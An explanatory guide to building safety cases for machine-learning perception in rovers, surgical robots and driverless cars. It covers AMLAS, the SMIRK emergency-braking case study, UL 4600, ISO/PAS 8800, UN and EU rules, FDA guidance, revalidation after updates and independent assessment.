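If stopping loses one sol, a rover with 1,000 sols left should stop whenever the risk of losing the rover exceeds 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is lower would take about 3,000 similar encounters without a loss, which no rover team has. The stopping rule justifies more risk near the end of a mission, or when a robot is one of several in a one-hour search.

Stopping at every alarm would still waste much of the mission. If a rover checks one image per metre and 1% of images cause a false alarm, a 100-metre drive has a 63% chance of at least one needless stop, assuming independent errors. Frequent stops also lengthen the route if they lead to detours. *A GNC Architecture for Planetary Rovers with Autonomous Navigation Capabilities* (2019) notes that repeated local detours make the path less direct. It is therefore sensible to take a second picture or choose a gentler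 route first, and to stop fully if the doubt remains.

A rover can also lose science by driving on. Horton and colleagues point out that if scientists notice an interesting rock too late, the rover may have to drive back to it. A builder should therefore set separate thresholds for hazards and discoveries. A false discovery alarm may lead to only one extra picture, so the builder can accept many more of them than false hazard alarms that each waste a sol.

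## Assembling the safety case

A safety case states a claim about the machine's safety and explains why test results, monitor checks and driving records support it. Those records don't establish safety without this explanation, which has to be written so that other people can look for mistakes.

### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to count forceps before the surgeon closes the wound. The *claim* might be that the robot detects a missing pair in at least 999 of 1,000 counts. The *evidence* might be a test in which staff removed one pair from each of 3,000 trays and the robot detected the loss every time. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the trays were independent, they held the hospital's own instruments, and 3,000 is enough for 95% confidence. *Assumptions* are conditions the argument relies on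 but does not prove, such as that nurses lay the instruments in a single layer.

A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. If the robot tends to report shiny forceps twice, the total can be right while a pair is missing, and a test with old, dull instruments wouldn't reveal this error. Once the builder has written this defeater down, they can test shiny forceps, limit the claim to dull ones, or accept the remaining risk and say so.

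A safety case applies only to a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". If a second hospital buys the same robot but uses another maker's forceps, somebody has to check whether the argument still holds.

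### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, supported by the products in the table. The examples are for a car's pedestrian detector.

| Stage | What the team must produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the learned component, based on descriptions of the machine and its surroundings | Identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away |
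| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, and a check that they match stage 1 | Boxes at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, separate data for development, internal tests and verification, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them | Images from the height of the car's camera, at all times of day |
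| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The reason for choosing a confidence threshold |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have never seen, and a log of how the testers kept it hidden | Rain, fog and ice together |
| 6. Deployment | Test results from the complete machine, and a log of expected errors | A pedestrian who vanishes for a few frames behind a parked car |

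The third stage can reveal gaps in the data, but only for conditions that someone has listed, so it can't show that an object nobody thought of is missing. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a sign detector has to recognise 43 signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion. Software can check the data against all 16,856 combinations and list those that have no image.

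AMLAS also takes the safety requirements of the whole machine as given. If engineers left fallen cargo off their list of hazards, a detector could pass all six stages and the car could still hit a mattress. A builder who uses another company's large model, such as a vision-language model, usually can't supply full records for stages 3 and 4, because the company keeps its training data private. The safety case then has to rely more heavily on stages 5 and 6.

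### SMIRK, a published safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and published the code, the data and the complete safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against using it in a real car. It works in five steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds.
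2. A YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an OOD monitor compresses and rebuilds the part of the image around the box. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the object as unfamiliar.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

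An alarm from this monitor therefore prevents braking. Its purpose is to stop the car from braking for things that aren't pedestrians.

SMIRK's operating limits are very narrow. They cover only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and without other traffic. The road may contain at most one pedestrian and no other objects. The pedestrian must be standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. People sitting or lying on the road are outside the limits.

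#### Requirements and results

The table shows the main requirements and the results on the verification data. The result in the first row slightly understates performance because the calculation also counts images without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Find pedestrians within 80 m in at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss pedestrians within 50 m in at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
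| At most 0.1 false boxes per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK fails the third requirement without the monitor. Borg and colleagues report that it meets all of the requirements with the monitor, but they checked the last row against a limit of 3%. Their written requirement allows only 1%, and SMIRK fails that limit even with the monitor.

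Within 80 metres, the monitor rejected 307 false boxes but also 2,762 correct ones, all on pedestrians less than 50 metres away. The verification images show only three people, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The published counts imply that 2,546 of the wrongly rejected boxes, or 92%, were on the construction worker. His clothes are the most likely explanation, because the team had trained the monitor on people in casual and business clothes. In the internal test, which used two other new people in ordinary clothes, the monitor rejected only 21 correct boxes.

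A construction worker is an example of a known class in a rare form, and a car will certainly meet one. The average miss rate of 3.2% does not show how the miss rate for construction workers differs from the rate for the others. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter, so a single bad frame could stop the car from braking for the worker at all.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape, such as a cone or a cube, and repeated the scenes with small random changes. SMIRK braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenes and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a shape.

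#### Which claims would survive

The 208,884 images in the verification set come from only 1,848 scenes with the three people and 40 scenes with two plain shapes, so they provide little support for claims about anything else.

| SMIRK's claim | Unusual object | Duplicated object |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes for a pedestrian in its path | Doubtful, given the construction worker | Unknown, because no image shows two pedestrians |
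| It doesn't brake for anything else | Supported only for plain shapes | Doubtful for a poster of a person, which may look familiar to both the detector and the monitor |
| It locates a pedestrian to within 50 cm | Probably true of other upright people | Could fail if one box covers two people, because its centre lies between them |
| It processes at least ten images a second | Very probably true | Probably true, since the slowest image took 52 milliseconds |

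Reporting one pedestrian twice would do little harm here, because SMIRK only needs to know whether there is a pedestrian. Merging two pedestrians into one box could be worse, because the monitor stretches or squeezes the contents of each box to the proportions of an average pedestrian. Two people in one wide box would come out very thin, and the monitor might reject them both.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the simulator's limitations. Hardly anything in a scene changes except the clouds, so the detector had very few examples of things that aren't pedestrians. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

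The larger problem for anyone copying this case is the hazard analysis. It rates a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can still brake, and false braking as almost impossible to control. The first rating would not carry over to a driverless car, which has no driver to brake. SMIRK also leaves braking for a mattress or a deer to the car's other systems, so the safety case for the whole car would have to show that those systems exist and work.

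### An evidence table for unusual and duplicated objects

A builder can put the main claims about unusual and duplicated objects on one page. The table below has invented entries for a driverless car. In a real table, the last column should give a name, an employer, a date and the software version tested.

| Claim | Test or record | What would defeat it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car avoids fallen objects taller than 20 cm, whatever they are | 300 staged encounters without a miss, using kinds of object absent from the training data | Real cargo that is thinner, darker or softer than the staged objects | Testers who chose the objects and hid them from the developers |
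| It finds people in rare clothing or poses, and the monitor doesn't suppress them | Miss rates for each group, with the monitor on and off | A good average that hides one group | An assessor who recalculated the rates from the raw output |
| An alarm comes early enough for the car to stop | Track runs with unfamiliar objects, including any that got no box | Rain, a higher speed or a slower computer | Testers, with the assessor present at some runs |
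| It treats two people standing close together as two | Staged pairs at many spacings, with the candidates from before NMS | A changed overlap limit, or an export that switches NMS on | Engineers from another project |
| A double report doesn't cause dangerous braking | Recorded drives replayed with a second box added | A tracker that predicts a separate path for the second box | The team responsible for braking |
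| It doesn't brake for a poster, but does for a person in front of one | Staged posters at several distances, with and without a person | A mirror, or a poster too far away for the lidar | An outside laboratory |
| New kinds of object are rare enough on this route | Good–Turing estimate from a year of logs | A new city or season | A statistician outside the development team |

The first row uses the 300 encounters from the earlier example, where the tolerable miss rate was 1%. If a builder can't fill in the third column, the most likely reason is that nobody has tried to disprove the claim.

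### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it wouldn't cover a driver aid like SMIRK. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, requires a safety case that argues credibly that the machine will detect and classify relevant objects within its operational design domain (UL, 2023). The developer must justify its own combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests. The standard sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't prescribe lidar or any other sensor.

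UL 4600 requires some specific records, such as a log of hazards, but UL notes that it sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A supplier who says a car conforms to UL 4600 is therefore describing the quality of the safety case, not the car's miss rate. The buyer still needs to ask which objects the supplier counted as relevant and how often the car missed them.

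ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote their case. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its datasets throughout their life, analyse the causes of its errors, test it, present an assurance argument and monitor it after release. AMLAS has a similar sequence, so a team that has followed it should already have much of the material.

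### What the law requires

The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, and light vehicles in categories L6 and L7 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The underlying treaty gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late December 2026. At the same meeting, the UN body adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It becomes binding in such a country only if that country writes it into national law.

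Both rely more on an audited safety management system, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft had no single performance threshold. Developers can therefore choose tests that suit unusual objects, but approval depends on how well the authority examines the argument. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

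The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. As passed in 2024, it counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside conformity check, as many medical devices do. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. Surgical robots mostly belong to the first group. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so most of these duties don't apply to cars directly.

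In the United States, the two most relevant FDA documents are a final guidance and a draft guidance. Both cover medical devices with AI software, which would probably include a robot that counts instruments but not one that only delivers linen. The final guidance, dated 18 August 2025, concerns updates. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe future changes in a *predetermined change control plan* and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make them without a new application for each one. Retraining the forceps counter on another maker's forceps might fit such a plan, with the tests and pass marks agreed beforehand. Letting the robot decide when the surgeon may close the wound would be a new use and would almost certainly need a new application.

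FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of a device, including data management and what to submit for approval. It was still a draft on 2 May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026). FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who departs from it should expect questions.

None of these rules was written for planetary rovers. A rover's safety case has to satisfy the space agency that pays for the mission.

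### What to repeat after a model update

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and UL 4600 requires the safety case to cover each new software version. How much else the team should repeat depends on the change, and the table gives a reasonable minimum.

| Change | Repeat at least |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Tests for misses, wrong names, merges and double reports, then monitor calibration and tests of the complete machine |
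| New confidence threshold, overlap limit or text prompt | The same tests, though the training records remain valid |
| New camera, or a new position for the old one | A check that the old images still match what the camera sees, then everything in the first row |
| New city, hospital or landing site | Encounter rates, the Good–Turing estimate and tests with local objects |
| New planning software | Tests of the complete machine, even if recognition hasn't changed |

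Engineers can easily forget to recheck the monitor after retraining, which changes the internal features that many monitors rely on. The old alarm threshold may then accept far more or far fewer objects than before. The last row covers cases like Waymo's school-bus fault.

Verification data also become less useful with repeated use. If developers learn which images the last version failed on, they can train the next one on similar images, and a pass is then weaker evidence of how it will handle new objects. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues want testers to hide the data from developers. A builder who releases an update every month should add new objects to the hidden set each time and retire those the developers have seen.

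#### Connecting field reports to claims

A field report is most useful when someone connects it to the claim it contradicts. Suppose the safety case claims that a fleet misses at most one piece of fallen cargo in 1,000, and the fleet meets 2,000 pieces a month. If the claim is true, the fleet should average at most two misses a month. Seven or more misses in one month would have a probability of only about 0.5%, so the company should treat the claim as false, restrict where the cars drive and look for the cause.

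UL 4600 calls a measurement of this kind a *safety performance indicator*. The limit has to be in place before the reports arrive, or managers will be tempted to explain each one away. Some reports matter without any statistics. For example, if the case includes the claim that the car always stops for a person in front of a poster, one video of it driving on is enough to reopen that claim. If a report doesn't contradict any claim, the case has probably left out a hazard.

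The reports need to draw on more than the detector's log, which omits the objects the detector missed. Hawkins and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal states, as well as the assumptions in the safety case, such as the light level. Sudden braking, calls to remote assistants and complaints from the public can reveal other misses. Draft guidance for the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also covers occurrences that manufacturers must report after deployment.

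### Whether a developer can judge its own case

People agree that developers should write the safety case, because they know the machine best, but disagree about who should decide whether it is good enough. A developer can argue that outsiders lack the expertise, slow down releases and put trade secrets at risk. But the people who built the machine usually want to release it, and they are likely to overlook the same hazards in the safety case that they overlooked in the design.

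UL 4600 takes a middle position by requiring an independent assessor who may work for the same company. In an early version, the assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Under the second edition, the assessor must now examine the technical substance too, and must be at arm's length from the development team, as Koopman explains in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*.

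The company doesn't have to publish the case or even announce that it conforms to the standard. Koopman says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". He encourages companies to use an outside assessor. UL calls a trusted third party crucial, but its opinion carries less weight because it sells such assessments.

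SMIRK shows that independence alone doesn't guarantee a good check. Engineers from a company that hadn't helped develop the model led its verification, yet they accepted the 3% limit in place of the written 1%. Anyone can find the discrepancy by comparing the requirement with the table of results in the published documents. Because the industrial partners were worried about liability, the project also removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which makes the "who checked it" column hard to fill in.

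On balance, a developer's own safety case isn't enough for a machine that can kill someone who never agreed to the risk. An assessor from outside the company should review it, with access to the raw results and the freedom to report problems to the regulator. For a rover, where the main risk is losing the mission, engineers from another project may be independent enough. Either way, the assessor should run some tests as well as read about them. Buying 20 unusual objects that the developers haven't seen and putting them in front of the machine takes a day or two, and it can expose a weak claim that reviewers missed in months of reading documents.
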